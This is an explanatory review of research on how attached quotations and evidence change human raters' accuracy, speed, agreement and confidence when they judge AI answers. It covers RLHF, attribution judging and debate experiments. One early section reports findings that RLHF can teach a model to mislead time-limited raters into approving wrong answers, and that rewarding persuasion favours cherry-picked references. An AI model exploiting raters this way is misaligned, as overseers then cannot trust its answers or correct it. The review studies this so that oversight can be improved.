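# How attached quotations affect the accuracy and speed of human raters

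## Quotations shown to raters and how their effect is measured

A rater is a person who judges claims or answers, now usually written by an AI model, for a company or research team. (In experiments where two AI models argue opposite sides of a question, the rater is usually called a judge.) Raters often see source material, which may be a link, a passage from a web page, or a quotation (words copied exactly from a source). Several research teams have measured how this evidence affects raters' accuracy, speed, agreement and confidence. Their results are easy to misread because the same quotation can raise one of these measures and lower another.

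Many raters are contractors. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reported that OpenAI is hiring hundreds of them to read real ChatGPT conversations. Each contractor reads a user's prompt, summarises what the user seems to want, and rates and critiques several answers. Anthropic told Cox that it also uses human review. Raters may have little time for this work. Bansal (2025), in *How thousands of ‘overworked, underpaid’ humans train Google’s AI to seem smart*, reported that the time one Google rater was given to read, fact-check and rate about 500 words fell from 30 minutes to 15.

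Developers use ratings to compare models and to train them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters score answers, a reward model learns to predict those scores, and the developer then trains the main model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, therefore distinguish whether an answer is correct, whether a rater with limited time approves of it, and what the reward model predicts. Training acts on the reward model's prediction, so if raters regularly approve a certain kind of wrong answer, training can encourage more of them. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) traces this problem to the gap between what is good and what people rate as good.

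Researchers dispute how strongly ordinary training exploits that gap. Wen and colleagues gave raters three minutes per question to judge answers about a long text, written by a version of Llama 2, a 2023 model. The raters accepted 41.0% of the wrong answers before RLHF and 65.1% afterwards. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in ‘Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF’ valid?*, then found that the reward model had never received the text, and that the model in training had received so little of it that 86 to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. When they fixed a related version of the experiment and used a newer model, training raised the share of correct answers from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the human ratings. The original figures are still good evidence that hurried raters can accept most of the wrong answers they see, but they don't reliably show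 how normal training affects a model.

AI models now do some of the rating, and can be more accurate than people. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) built an AI fact-checker that judged 87.7% of chatbot sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for the people they recruited. But both were scored against labels from other, more careful people, and developers also use human ratings to train and test AI raters.

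### Why developers attach evidence

A rater who sees only an answer has to know the subject or research it. OpenAI and DeepMind tried to spare raters that work with two early systems. OpenAI trained WebGPT to collect passages while browsing (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, *WebGPT*, 2021). DeepMind trained GopherCite to give an exact quotation, because raters can check one faster than a whole page (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, 2022).

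Nakano and colleagues expected references to make raters' feedback more accurate, because judging whether sources support a claim is easier than judging whether the claim is true. They also expected raters to agree more often, because it is easier to write a clear procedure for judging support. However, they warned that rewarding a model for convincing raters encourages it to pick convincing references, even if these don't represent the evidence fairly.

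### Forms of attached evidence

If a rater is checking the claim that the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1932, a link leads to a page about the bridge, where the rater has to find the date. A retrieved passage is a paragraph or so that a search system has pulled from such a page, and it may or may not contain the date. A quotation, which some studies call a snippet, gives only the words that bear on the claim. A highlight marks those words within the surrounding text, so the rater can still read what comes before and after.

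Research on AI systems that cite sources most often uses whole documents or paragraphs as evidence. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025) surveyed 134 papers and found that 43% used whole documents, 40% used paragraphs, 12% used single sentences, and 2% used individual words or parts of words.

A rater who sees only source text has to judge the claim from that evidence, while explanations and verdicts supply a judgment, which may be wrong. An explanation is text by a person or a model that argues for a conclusion, for instance that the claim is right because the source dates the opening to March 1932. A verdict is the conclusion alone, "accurate" or "inaccurate", sometimes with a confidence score.

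Exact copying guarantees only that the quoted words appear in the source. Jain and colleagues told their raters that the quoted text was certain to come from the web page but could still be untrustworthy, insufficient or irrelevant. They also never showed quotations without the search results behind them. Experiments often combine several kinds of help in this way, and so measure only their combined effect.

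### Truth judgments and attribution judgments

A truth judgment is a decision on whether a claim is true. An attribution judgment is a decision on whether a given source supports the claim, whether or not the claim is true. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) describes a test for attribution. Given a source P and a statement s, the rater decides whether it would be right to say "According to P, s". Suppose P says that George Harrison was born in February 1943 and that his first solo album was released in November 1968. The statement that he was 25 when the album came out passes, although P never mentions his age, because it can be calculated from those dates. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately leave P's reliability out of the test. A false statement can therefore pass if the source contains the same mistake, and a true one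 fails if the cited source is irrelevant.

In practice, judging whether a quotation supports an answer overlaps with judging whether the answer is true. Menick and colleagues told raters to mark an answer as supported only if the evidence convinced them that the whole answer was true, and as unsupported if they knew it was false. Even so, the two judgments gave different results on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions. Raters who saw answers with their quotations found 59.3% of them plausible and supported. Raters judged only 22.2% of the same answers truthful and informative when they saw lists of known correct and incorrect answers instead of the quotations. For example, when asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, the model answered "wings" and quoted a page that reported the company's slogan.

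The questions were chosen to be tricky, so the gap will usually be smaller on other questions. It is still worth checking which of the two judgments the raters in any experiment made.

### Accuracy, acceptance and error detection

To score raters, researchers need a reference label for each item, that is, an answer they treat as correct. For the reading questions that Wen and colleagues used, three to five people without a time limit had supplied it. A rater's score is then a measure of how closely hurried work matches careful work. Three measures follow from it:

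- **Accuracy** is the share of all items on which the rater's label matches the reference label.
- **Acceptance rate** is the share of all items that raters mark as correct.
- **Error detection rate** is the share of wrong items that raters mark as wrong. Wen and colleagues report its complement, the false positive rate: 65.1% false positives means 34.9% error detection.

If *p* is the share of answers that are correct, *a* the share of correct answers that raters accept, and *d* the error detection rate, then

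accuracy = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *d*.

Accuracy alone can mislead. In an invented example, 70 of 100 answers are correct. Without quotations, raters accept 80% of the correct answers and 40% of the wrong ones. With quotations, they become more willing to accept any answer, and they accept 95% of the correct ones and 65% of the wrong ones.

| | Without quotations | With quotations |
|---|---|---|
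| Correct answers accepted | 80% | 95% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 40% | 65% |
| Error detection rate | 60% | 35% |
| Accuracy if 70 of 100 answers are correct | 74% | 77% |
| Accuracy if 40 of 100 answers are correct | 68% | 59% |

When 70 of 100 answers are correct, quotations seem to raise rater accuracy by three points. Raters accept 10.5 correct answers they would otherwise have rejected, but also 7.5 more wrong ones. If raters behave the same way when only 40 answers are correct, quotations lower accuracy by nine points. The gains and losses are equal when 62.5% of the answers are correct.

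An experimenter can thus change whether quotations raise or lower measured accuracy by choosing different answers to rate. If a strong model wrote the answers and 90% were correct, quotations would raise accuracy from 78% to 89%, but raters would still miss nearly two thirds of the errors. A rater who accepted every answer without reading it would score 90%. When the purpose of rating is to catch mistakes, the error detection rate is the figure to look for, together with the share of correct answers that raters wrongly reject, because a rater who rejects everything catches every error.

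### Agreement between raters

Agreement is how often raters give the same label to the same item. Researchers often report it as a sign of quality, and it is easy to measure because it needs no reference label, but it cannot reveal mistakes that raters share. In the following invented example, two raters judge 100 answers.

| | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 60 | 20 | 80 |
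| Only rater A accepts | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Only rater B accepts | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Both reject | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The two raters agree on 90 answers, and both are wrong on 22 of them. Each catches only 9 of the 30 errors. Quotations could easily produce this pattern, because two people who read the same misleading sentence are likely to draw the same false conclusion.

Some agreement would also arise if both raters labelled at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

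kappa = (*Po* − *Pe*) / (1 − *Pe*),

where *Po* is the observed agreement and *Pe* the agreement that chance would produce. To get *Pe*, as *Inter-Coder Agreement in One-to-Many Classification* explains, one multiplies the two raters' shares for each label and adds up the products. Both raters here accept 85% and reject 15%, so *Pe* is 0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.745, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745), or about 0.61. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

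*Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* writes the same formula as one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. Krippendorff's alpha has this form too, but it pools the labels of all raters, so it works with more than two raters and with missing labels. The pool here holds 170 acceptances and 30 rejections. Two labels drawn from it at random differ with probability 2 × 170 × 30 / (200 × 199), about 0.256. The raters differ on 10% of the answers, so alpha is 1 − 0.10 / 0.256, again about 0.61.

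The correction matters for quotations in particular. If any two raters in the earlier example, where 70 of 100 answers are correct, make their mistakes independently, they agree on 63% of the answers without quotations and on 80% with them. Kappa, however, rises only from 0.15 to 0.16. The raters agree more because they accept more answers, so the higher agreement is not the less noisy feedback developers hoped for.

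One weakness of kappa is that it falls when one label dominates. If the two raters in the table had each accepted exactly half of the answers, the same 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.80. Statisticians have criticised how Cohen's kappa estimates chance agreement, and *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet’s Chance Agreement Model* discusses a popular alternative by Gwet. It is safest to read the raw percentage and the chance-corrected figure together.

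### Time and confidence

Time per item runs from when a rater sees the item to when they judge it. Some teams report ratings per hour instead. Faster rating is only useful if raters still catch errors, since the fastest way to rate is to accept every item without reading it. If all raters have a limit of, say, three minutes per item and use most of it, a quotation that speeds up their work will raise accuracy, but the recorded times may barely change.

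Confidence is the rater's own estimate of how likely a judgment is to be right. Wen and colleagues instead asked raters for the chance that the model's answer was correct, in steps of 25 points from 0 to 100%, and counted anything above 50% as acceptance. Well-calibrated raters are right about three quarters of the time when they claim 75% confidence. Pay can distort these estimates. Wen and colleagues set their bonuses to discourage raters from choosing 50%, so they caution against reading the numbers as true probabilities. If a quotation raises confidence more than accuracy, raters become more confident in their wrong judgments.

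### The comparison condition

Every claim that quotations help is a claim that they help more than something else, and experiments differ in what the other raters get.

Quotations most easily show a benefit when the comparison group gets no evidence. If the claim concerns an obscure fact, almost any relevant text will make raters more accurate than guessing would, so the result mostly measures how much they did not know. It does not show whether a quotation is a good way to present evidence, because a link or a full page might have worked as well.

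A quotation's effect can be measured by comparing raters who see it with raters who see the whole document. The document contains everything in the quotation and more, so a patient rater with unlimited time should do at least as well with it. The quotation can improve on the document only by saving raters time and attention, and it can lead to worse judgments if it omits a nearby qualification. The result will depend on the document's length and the raters' deadline.

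For professional fact-checking, the natural baseline is raters doing their own search. Jain and colleagues used this baseline, letting their "unassisted" raters research each sentence online. Such raters are much harder to improve on than people who see only the claim, and a small gain over them can matter more than a large gain over guesswork. The choice of baseline also affects whether researchers detect over-reliance, which means following an AI system when it is wrong. They measure over-reliance as a fall in accuracy below that of unassisted raters, so a weak baseline can hide it. Under-reliance is the opposite failure, in which raters do not use correct help.

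Researchers can also hold the answer fixed and change only the quotation, to test whether raters read it or are swayed by its mere presence. Menick and colleagues did this with answers already known to be good. Raters found 83.5% of them plausible and supported when shown a well-chosen paragraph, but 3.5% when the evidence was a random sentence from the same Wikipedia article, so irrelevant text did not fool them. A relevant but misleading quotation is a harder test, and the result depends on who chose it: a neutral researcher, an AI assistant, or the model whose answer is under review.

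## Judging whether a cited source supports a claim

Raters who judge attribution always have a source in front of them, so their judgments show how consistently people read evidence once they have it. They agree on most items, though raw percentages overstate their agreement, and they have the most trouble when a source supports only part of a claim.

### A judgment in two stages

Rashkin and colleagues had raters judge whether it would be right to say "According to P, s", where P is the source and s is the statement being checked. Raters did this in two stages. The rater first sees the AI's output and any earlier conversation, but no source, and decides whether all of the output is understandable. If it is, the rater then sees the source and decides whether it supports all of the information in the output, answering "no" if even one detail is unsupported.

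The order matters because raters can use the source to fill gaps in an unclear sentence. "He was 25 years old" is unclear unless the reader knows who "he" is, but a rater with a biography on the screen may supply the name without noticing. The researchers found that they had to hide the source at this stage to keep raters strict.

Nine full-time raters in Hyderabad, all trained for this work, judged the output of several small language models on four tasks. Five raters judged each output. The table below gives their raw agreement and Krippendorff's alpha.

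| Task | Understandable: raw agreement | Understandable: alpha | Supported: raw agreement | Supported: alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in a conversation (QReCC) | 96% | 0.91 | 89% | 0.76 |
| Replies based on Wikipedia (Wizard of Wikipedia) | 93% | 0.60 | 88% | 0.79 |
| News summaries (CNN/Daily Mail) | 80% | 0.46 | 89% | 0.69 |
| Descriptions of tables (ToTTo) | 95% | 0.84 | 92% | 0.74 |

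Agreement on support, measured by alpha, was lowest for news summaries, which were longer than the other outputs and had to be checked against whole articles. The support figures exclude some of the hardest cases, because raters did not judge support for outputs they found unclear.

The researchers gave a trained model the source passage in some cases and withheld it in others, and the ratings reflected this difference. On the conversational questions, raters found support for 87 to 88% of the understandable answers written with the passage, but only 22 to 25% of those written without it.

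To compare the raters with experts, two of the paper's authors judged 50 outputs from each of two tasks and settled their differences by discussion. Individual raters agreed with these experts 78% of the time (alpha 0.54) on whether the source supported a conversational answer, but with each other 89% of the time (0.76). For news summaries, they agreed with the experts on source support 86% of the time (0.61). They agreed with the experts 60% of the time on whether a summary was understandable, with an alpha of −0.04, which is no better than chance.

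The raters were usually more lenient than the experts. In one case, an answer said that John Mayer had created a charity fund in 2002, and the passage said the same of "mayer". The raters accepted the passage as support, but the experts did not, because "mayer" might have been someone else. Either view is defensible, so many of these disagreements are about how strict to be.

A project lead from the raters' own team had also audited samples of their work and scored their quality at 96 to 99%. Evidently, people who train together can come to share a standard that outsiders would not apply.

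### Citations in AI search engines

In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) applied the same test to the commercial products Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. They collected answers in February and March 2023 and recruited 34 raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each rater had passed a qualification test and received personal feedback on it.

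A rater first scored an answer for fluency and helpfulness without seeing its citations, then removed any sentences that needed no source. For each remaining citation, the rater read the web page and judged whether it supported the sentence fully, partially or not at all. If a sentence had several citations, the rater also decided whether together they fully supported it.

Raters who chose full or partial support had to paste in the shortest set of sentences that justified the label. The study's agreement figures therefore come from raters who searched whole web pages for quotations themselves, which is harder than judging quotations already attached.

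On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to. These figures are for products from early 2023 and are weak evidence about current ones.

Most answers had a single rater. To measure agreement, Liu and colleagues had three people rate each of 250 randomly chosen answers. Pairs of raters gave the same label 82.0% of the time on whether a citation supported its sentence, and 82.2% of the time on whether a sentence's citations together fully supported it.

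### What 82% agreement can hide

The same raters agreed more often about helpfulness (86.4%) and fluency (88.5%). These higher rates may not contradict the WebGPT team's hope that judging support would make raters more consistent. The average helpfulness score was 4.50 out of 5, and the researchers merged the five points into "disagree", "neutral" and "agree" before comparing raters. If almost every label is "agree", two raters will usually match by chance.

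Correcting the support figures for chance requires the share of each label, which the paper does not give. The 51.5% figure can't be used instead, because it counts sentences with no citation as unsupported, and raters had no page to check those against. The table shows what 82.2% would mean for different shares, assuming that there are two labels, "fully supported" and "not fully supported", and that both raters use each label at the same rate.

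| Share of "fully supported" labels | Agreement expected by chance | Kappa if raters agree on 82.2% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.64 |
| 70% | 58% | 0.58 |
| 80% | 68% | 0.44 |
| 90% | 82% | 0.01 |

So the same percentage could reflect fairly consistent judgment or almost none. For single citations, if three quarters of the labels were "full support", close to the 74.5% figure, then 82.0% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.52 to 0.56, depending on how the remaining labels divide between partial and no support. That is moderate agreement, but the estimate is rough because the 74.5% also includes some citations that gave only partial support.

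The Wikipedia-based replies in Rashkin and colleagues' study show the same effect in real data. Raters agreed more often on whether a reply was understandable (93%) than on whether the source supported it (88%), yet alpha was lower for understandability (0.60) than for support (0.79). Nearly all the replies were understandable, so agreeing on that took little skill.

### Partial support

Hu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Evaluate Complex Attribution in QA?*, looked more closely at where raters disagree. They built CAQA, a set of about 161,000 questions with answers and citations, to test AI judges. It uses four labels:

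- **Supportive:** the source fully supports the answer.
- **Partially supportive:** the source lacks some of the facts needed to reach the answer.
- **Contradictory:** the source leads to a different answer.
- **Irrelevant:** the source contains nothing that helps to reach the answer.

To check the labels, three of the authors rated 400 items from CAQA and 300 from ALCE, an earlier benchmark for AI answers with citations. Fleiss' kappa, which can measure agreement among more than two raters, was 0.780 for CAQA and 0.748 for ALCE. These raters had an advantage because they were applying their own definitions. They also dropped 2 unclear items from CAQA and 24 from ALCE before calculating agreement.

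Their final ALCE set has 104 supportive, 58 partially supportive, 25 contradictory and 28 irrelevant items. If they assigned labels in roughly these proportions, a kappa of 0.748 corresponds to raw agreement of about 83%, almost the same as the 82% among Liu and colleagues' paid raters. The kappa is higher than the estimate for those raters mainly because the labels are spread more evenly across the categories.

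The three authors agreed most on "supportive", then on "irrelevant", and less on "partially supportive" and "contradictory". They often confused "partially supportive" with "irrelevant". To tell them apart, a rater has to divide the answer into small facts and look for each one in the source. Hu and colleagues report that raters who didn't know the subject fell back on matching keywords. Contradictions were also hard to judge. One answer in the paper says that George Pal directed a production called Puppetoons, and the source says that Arnold Leibovit directed *The Puppetoon Movie*. To call this a contradiction, a rater has to decide that the two titles refer to the same production.

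Another of their examples shows how one claim can attract three labels. The claim is that Heath Ledger plays Patrick in the film *10 Things I Hate About You*. The cited text describes the film as a 1999 romantic comedy and lists Ledger among its stars, but names no roles. The claim contains two facts:

1. Heath Ledger acts in the film. The source supports this.
2. His character is Patrick. The source does not mention this.

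The correct label is therefore "partially supportive". A rater who stops reading after seeing the actor's name next to the film's title will choose "supportive". Another may decide that the source gives no support because it doesn't answer the question of who plays Patrick.

The paper's guidelines make the boundary between "irrelevant" and "partially supportive" harder to find. They pair nearly the same claim with a plot summary that describes Patrick but names no actor, and they label the summary "irrelevant". But the summary confirms that the film has a character called Patrick, so a rater who counted that as one of the claim's facts would choose "partially supportive".

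### How the choice of labels changes agreement

Many disagreements between raters involve partial support, so researchers can change their agreement figures by merging or splitting labels. In this invented example, two raters judge 100 claims.

| | Rater B: full | Rater B: partial | Rater B: none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: full | 50 | 7 | 0 |
| Rater A: partial | 7 | 12 | 6 |
| Rater A: none | 0 | 6 | 12 |

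With three labels, the two raters agree on 50 + 12 + 12 = 74 claims. If the researcher merges "partial" and "none" into "not fully supported", the 12 disagreements between those labels disappear and agreement rises to 86. Splitting a label lowers agreement. Suppose "none" is split into "contradictory" and "irrelevant", both raters use the two new labels equally often, and they differ on 4 of the 12 claims that both had labelled "none". Agreement then falls from 74 to 70.

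| Labels | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Full, partial, contradictory, irrelevant | 70% | 0.50 |
| Full, partial, none | 74% | 0.55 |
| Fully supported or not | 86% | 0.71 |
| At least some support or none | 88% | 0.59 |

Merging labels can raise or lower kappa, but it can never lower raw agreement, because raters who already agreed still do. The last row has the highest raw agreement but a lower kappa than the row above, because 82% of the labels are now "at least some support" and more matches are expected by chance.

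*Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues, 2026) describes FullCite, a system that makes an AI model follow each claim with an exact quotation. Two of the authors and GPT-5.4 scored how well 50 quotations supported their claims, on a scale from 1 to 5. Most disagreements were between neighbouring scores, typically 1 and 2. The team merged 1 and 2 into "no support" and 4 and 5 into "full support", and kept 3 as "partial support". This removes disagreements between 1 and 2 but keeps those between 2 and 3, although both are one point apart.

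The merging is reasonable if nobody needs the finer scale. But it means the 88 to 92% agreement in Rashkin and colleagues' study, where raters answered yes or no, can't be compared directly with the 82.0% in Liu and colleagues' study, where raters could also choose partial support.

### What the judgments cost

Checking support is slow even when the evidence is attached. For *HAGRID*, Kamalloo, Jafari and colleagues (2023) hired four experienced raters to judge answers that GPT-3.5 had written from Wikipedia passages. The raters decided whether each answer was informative, meaning useful as a response to the question, and whether the cited passages supported every sentence. They were given the passages, nearly three per question on average, but judging support still took three to five times as long as judging informativeness because they had to read every cited passage carefully.

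The project took about 1,400 hours and cost roughly $21,000, at $15.20 an hour. The raters judged all 4,532 answers for informativeness, but the budget covered support judgments for only 1,911 of them. The raters judged 73% of the answers in the training set and 71% in the development set to be fully supported.

Raters get faster with practice. The average time that Rashkin and colleagues' raters spent on a conversational answer fell from 137 seconds at the start of the main work to 73 seconds at the end. The time spent on news summaries fell less, from 308 to 264 seconds. Raters generally agreed more on the tasks that took less time, and the researchers suspected that this was because there was less text to read. That explanation would favour short quotations, but the tasks also differed in subject matter and in the kind of writing raters judged.

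Reports by AI research agents, which search many sources and write long answers, are more expensive to check. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), which traces mistakes in such reports, raters earned $35 an hour and took about 10 minutes per task, so each task cost nearly $6.

### AI judges compared with people

Because of these costs, researchers increasingly leave support judgments to AI models and use people to check a sample. The largest comparison here comes from the 2024 round of TREC, a long-running series of search-technology evaluations. For *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) collected about 11,000 human judgments on answers from 45 systems. Raters compared each sentence with a passage of about 500 to 1,000 characters. They checked only the first citation for each sentence because the budget was limited.

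On 22 topics, human judges worked from scratch and gave the same label as GPT-4o, a 2024 model, 56% of the time. On 14 other topics they first saw GPT-4o's label, and the match rose to 72%. The paper's label counts make it possible to correct these figures for chance:

| | Full support | Partial support | No support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human judges, from scratch | 41% | 25% | 35% |
| GPT-4o, same items | 46% | 36% | 18% |
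| Human judges, shown GPT-4o's label | 44% | 26% | 31% |
| GPT-4o, same items | 49% | 32% | 19% |

Chance would produce 34% agreement when judges started from scratch and 35% when they saw the label. Correcting for this gives kappas of about 0.33 and 0.57. The higher value is hard to interpret because the topics also differed, and judges who saw the label may have noticed details they would otherwise have missed or may simply have followed it.

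GPT-4o chose "no support" about half as often as the people working from scratch, which makes it look too lenient. Thakur and colleagues examined the disagreements and had another person rejudge 537 of the pairs. In one comparison, this person's labels matched GPT-4o's better (kappa 0.27) than the original judge's (0.07), so some of the apparent leniency was probably human error. However, both kappas are low, and a single extra judge can't settle which labels were correct.

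Hu and colleagues also found that older general-purpose models were more lenient than people. They split 200 partially supported answers into individual facts and asked people and models which facts the source supported. People judged 58% of the facts to be supported, compared with 84% for GPT-4 and 93% for GPT-3.5. The models often responded to keywords shared by the claim and the source, much as the human raters did when they lacked background knowledge.

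Some comparisons found higher agreement. In *Verified Misguidance* (2026), which examines citations by AI models with web search, three people rated 200 samples for each of five features of the citations. GPT-4o mini agreed with their majority label with kappas of 0.788 to 0.879, and the people agreed with each other with an alpha of at least 0.811. These values are far above the 0.33 from TREC. The majority vote may explain part of the difference because it removes individual slips, while each TREC comparison relied on one person. The five features also covered more than whether a source supports a claim. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* also reports substantial agreement between the consensus of its raters and its automatic checks.

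Researchers often test an AI judge by comparing its scores with people's overall preferences, which reveals little about citations. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, studied a benchmark for scientific reports by research agents. The benchmark uses Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as its judge and includes citation support in its score. Five experts hired through Upwork ranked reports by overall quality. They agreed with each other 55.0% of the time, and the benchmark's scores matched their rankings 51.6% of the time. The team concluded that such rankings are best suited to comparing whole systems. To test a single measure such as citation support, experts have to judge it directly. In this study, they did so by checking five to eight central claims in each report against the cited evidence.

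Xing, Baldwin and Lau (2024), in *Evaluating Evidence Attribution in Generated Fact Checking Explanations*, tested support indirectly. They took AI-written explanations of why a claim was true or false, removed the markers for one citation, and asked five raters per claim to find the sentences that should cite that source. If the AI had cited accurately, raters should have been able to put the markers back. For GPT-4's explanations, raters' F1 score was 0.63 out of 1 when people had selected the evidence and 0.74 when GPT-4 had. F1 falls both when raters choose wrong sentences and when they miss right ones. A low score may mean that the AI cited the wrong source or that the raters overlooked the right sentence, and the method can't distinguish between the two.

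Xing and colleagues then gave the same task to AI judges. Large language models matched the human raters' judgments much better than entailment models, which are smaller systems that decide whether one text implies another. The entailment models received each sentence alone, while the language models and the people received the whole explanation. Both human and AI judges need enough context to understand a sentence before they can tell whether a source supports it.

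### Whether quotations make raters agree

None of these studies compared agreement on the same claims with and without quotations, for example by giving some raters the full document instead. Yeginbergen and colleagues used exact quotations but had no second group working from full documents. Rashkin and colleagues' raters worked first without the source and then with it, but they answered a different question each time. All the TREC judges saw the cited passage, and the two conditions differed in whether they also saw an AI's label.

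High agreement among raters on whether a source supports a claim could come from training, clear guidelines, easy items or shared leniency, so it does not show that quotations make raters consistent. To isolate the effect of quotations, researchers would have to randomly assign raters to see either a quotation or the full document for the same claims, and report how many unsupported claims each group caught.

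## Reading-comprehension questions under a time limit

*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi et al., 2022) compared raters with and without quotations on the same questions. Each rater had 90 seconds to answer a question about a long story, which they could open and search. Those who saw quotations were about five percentage points more accurate and took about a fifth less time. The gain is notable because the people who chose the quotations were paid to persuade, and at any given time half of them were defending wrong answers.

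### Questions that take 20 minutes to check

The questions came from a draft of QuALITY (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a set of 6,737 multiple-choice questions built to test how well AI models understand long texts. Most of the texts are science fiction stories, typically about 5,000 words long, and the rest are magazine articles and other non-fiction. Freelance writers, many of them teachers or literature graduates, read each text in full and wrote questions with four options.

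Two groups of people then tried the questions. Careful readers read the whole text with no time limit, and their majority vote, together with the writer's answer, became the reference label. Hurried readers studied the question and its options first. They then had 40 seconds to skim the text or search it for keywords, and five more seconds to answer after the text disappeared. Hurried readers were right 48.2% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Individual careful readers matched the reference label 91.2% of the time.

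The gap between careful and hurried readers is deliberate. Question writers earned a bonus for each question that most careful readers answered correctly and most hurried readers got wrong, and about half of the final questions fit that description.

The gap also makes the questions useful for studying how people might supervise AI on work they can't check in full. Researchers can't score raters on work that nobody can check, but they can score them on questions about a story because patient readers have already supplied the answers. In *A Small Negative Result on Debate*, Bowman (2022) explained that reading time stands in for expertise. The expert is someone who spends about 20 minutes reading the story, and the aim is to get reliable answers from people who haven't.

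A time limit is an imperfect substitute for a lack of expertise. A hurried reader can understand any sentence in the story once it is on the screen, but a layperson may not understand a quotation from a physics paper however long they look at it. The experiments therefore measure how quotations help people under time pressure, but provide little evidence about how they help people who don't know the subject.

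Researchers disagree about whether a few quotations can be enough to answer these questions. Pang and colleagues asked careful readers how much of the text each question required. For the harder half of the questions, 19% of the ratings were "a sentence or two", 55% were a long paragraph or two, and 26% were at least a third of the text, but the readers barely agreed with each other (alpha 0.12). The team also gave AI models extracts of about 300 words, chosen by using the correct answer to find the most relevant sentences. The best model reached 78.3%, about 15 points below people with the full text, and the team concluded that extracts were insufficient. For *L-Eval* (2023), a later test of AI models on long texts, researchers reviewed 202 of the questions and found that most could be solved by extracting paragraphs. The models in the earlier test were weak by later standards, so their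 failures may be due more to the models than to the extracts. A few well-chosen paragraphs are probably enough to answer most of the questions, but a single sentence often isn't.

### Quotations chosen by paid advocates

Parrish and colleagues reduced each question to two options, the correct one and a tempting wrong one. A wrong option counted as tempting if at least three of the five hurried readers chose it, or if more than half of the careful readers named it the best wrong option. About half of the wrong options met both criteria.

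Fourteen freelance writers read the stories. For each question, a writer argued for one assigned option in up to 500 characters and selected one to three quotations of up to 250 characters each. The researchers did not tell the writers which option was correct. Writers earned 10 cents for each judge who chose their option if it was right and 50 cents if it was wrong, because wrong answers are harder to defend.

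The judges were 194 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. They could study the question and both options for as long as they liked before starting a 90-second timer, which revealed one of three sets of material:

- the story alone
- the story and the quotations for both options
- the story, the quotations and the arguments for both options

Clicking on a quotation took the judge to that part of the story and highlighted it. When the timer ran out, everything except the question and options disappeared, and the judge had 30 seconds to answer. Three people judged each question in each condition. Every judge rotated through the conditions but never saw the same question twice. Judges earned 15 cents per question plus 40 cents for a correct answer, and learned immediately whether they were right.

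One question from the experiment asks what showed the humbleness of Si Pond, a space pilot. The correct option is that he didn't realise people in the Kudos Room, a fashionable bar, would consider him a celebrity. The wrong option is his quaint behaviour at a banquet where he received a gold watch. The advocates chose these quotations:

| For the correct option | For the wrong option |
|---|---|
| Si enjoys a drink in the sort of place he had dreamed about in space. | Si does not share other people's standards of a decent income. |
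| A woman notices his space pin, and her sudden change of tone disconcerts him. | He would rather retire on little money than make two or three more trips. |
| She marvels at meeting him, and he marvels at her beauty. | He would have preferred a more tangible reward than a gold watch. |

All six quotations are in the story, and none calls Si humble. The quotations for the wrong option arguably make him sound humbler, since they describe a man who wants little, but none describes his behaviour at the banquet, which is what the option is about. A judge who matches keywords will find "gold watch" in both the option and the quotation and may stop there. The quotations for the correct option also require an inference. If the woman's interest surprises Si, he probably did not expect anyone to recognise him.

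### What the quotations added

The paper reports accuracy separately for each way of choosing the wrong option.

| Who had found the wrong option tempting | Story alone | Story and quotations | Story, quotations and arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried and careful readers | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |
| Hurried readers only | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
| Careful readers only | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% |

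Overall accuracy appears only in a bar chart without numbers, but these figures narrow it down. The top row covers about half the questions, so overall accuracy must have been about 65 to 69% with the story alone, 73 to 74% with quotations, and 70 to 71% with quotations and arguments. Quotations therefore added 4.5 to 7.5 points overall.

The paper gives no significance test for this comparison. The released data covers 1,472 questions, so each figure in the top row is based on roughly 2,200 judgments. With that many judgments, chance would rarely produce a 5.3-point gap, but it could easily produce the 1.6-point gap between quotations alone and quotations with arguments. The arguments clearly did not help, and may have done slight harm.

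Quotations helped modestly. In the top row, judges with the story alone were about 23 points less accurate than careful readers, even though the careful readers chose among four options and the judges between two. Quotations closed roughly a quarter of that gap. Judges with quotations still got more than a quarter of the questions wrong, compared with the half they would have got wrong by guessing.

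Quotations also saved time. The median judge took 69 seconds with the story alone, 54 with quotations, and 57 with quotations and arguments. Two arguments of the maximum length come to about 170 words, which take most people over half a minute to read, yet adding them raised the median by only three seconds. Many judges must have skimmed the arguments or spent less time on the quotations and story.

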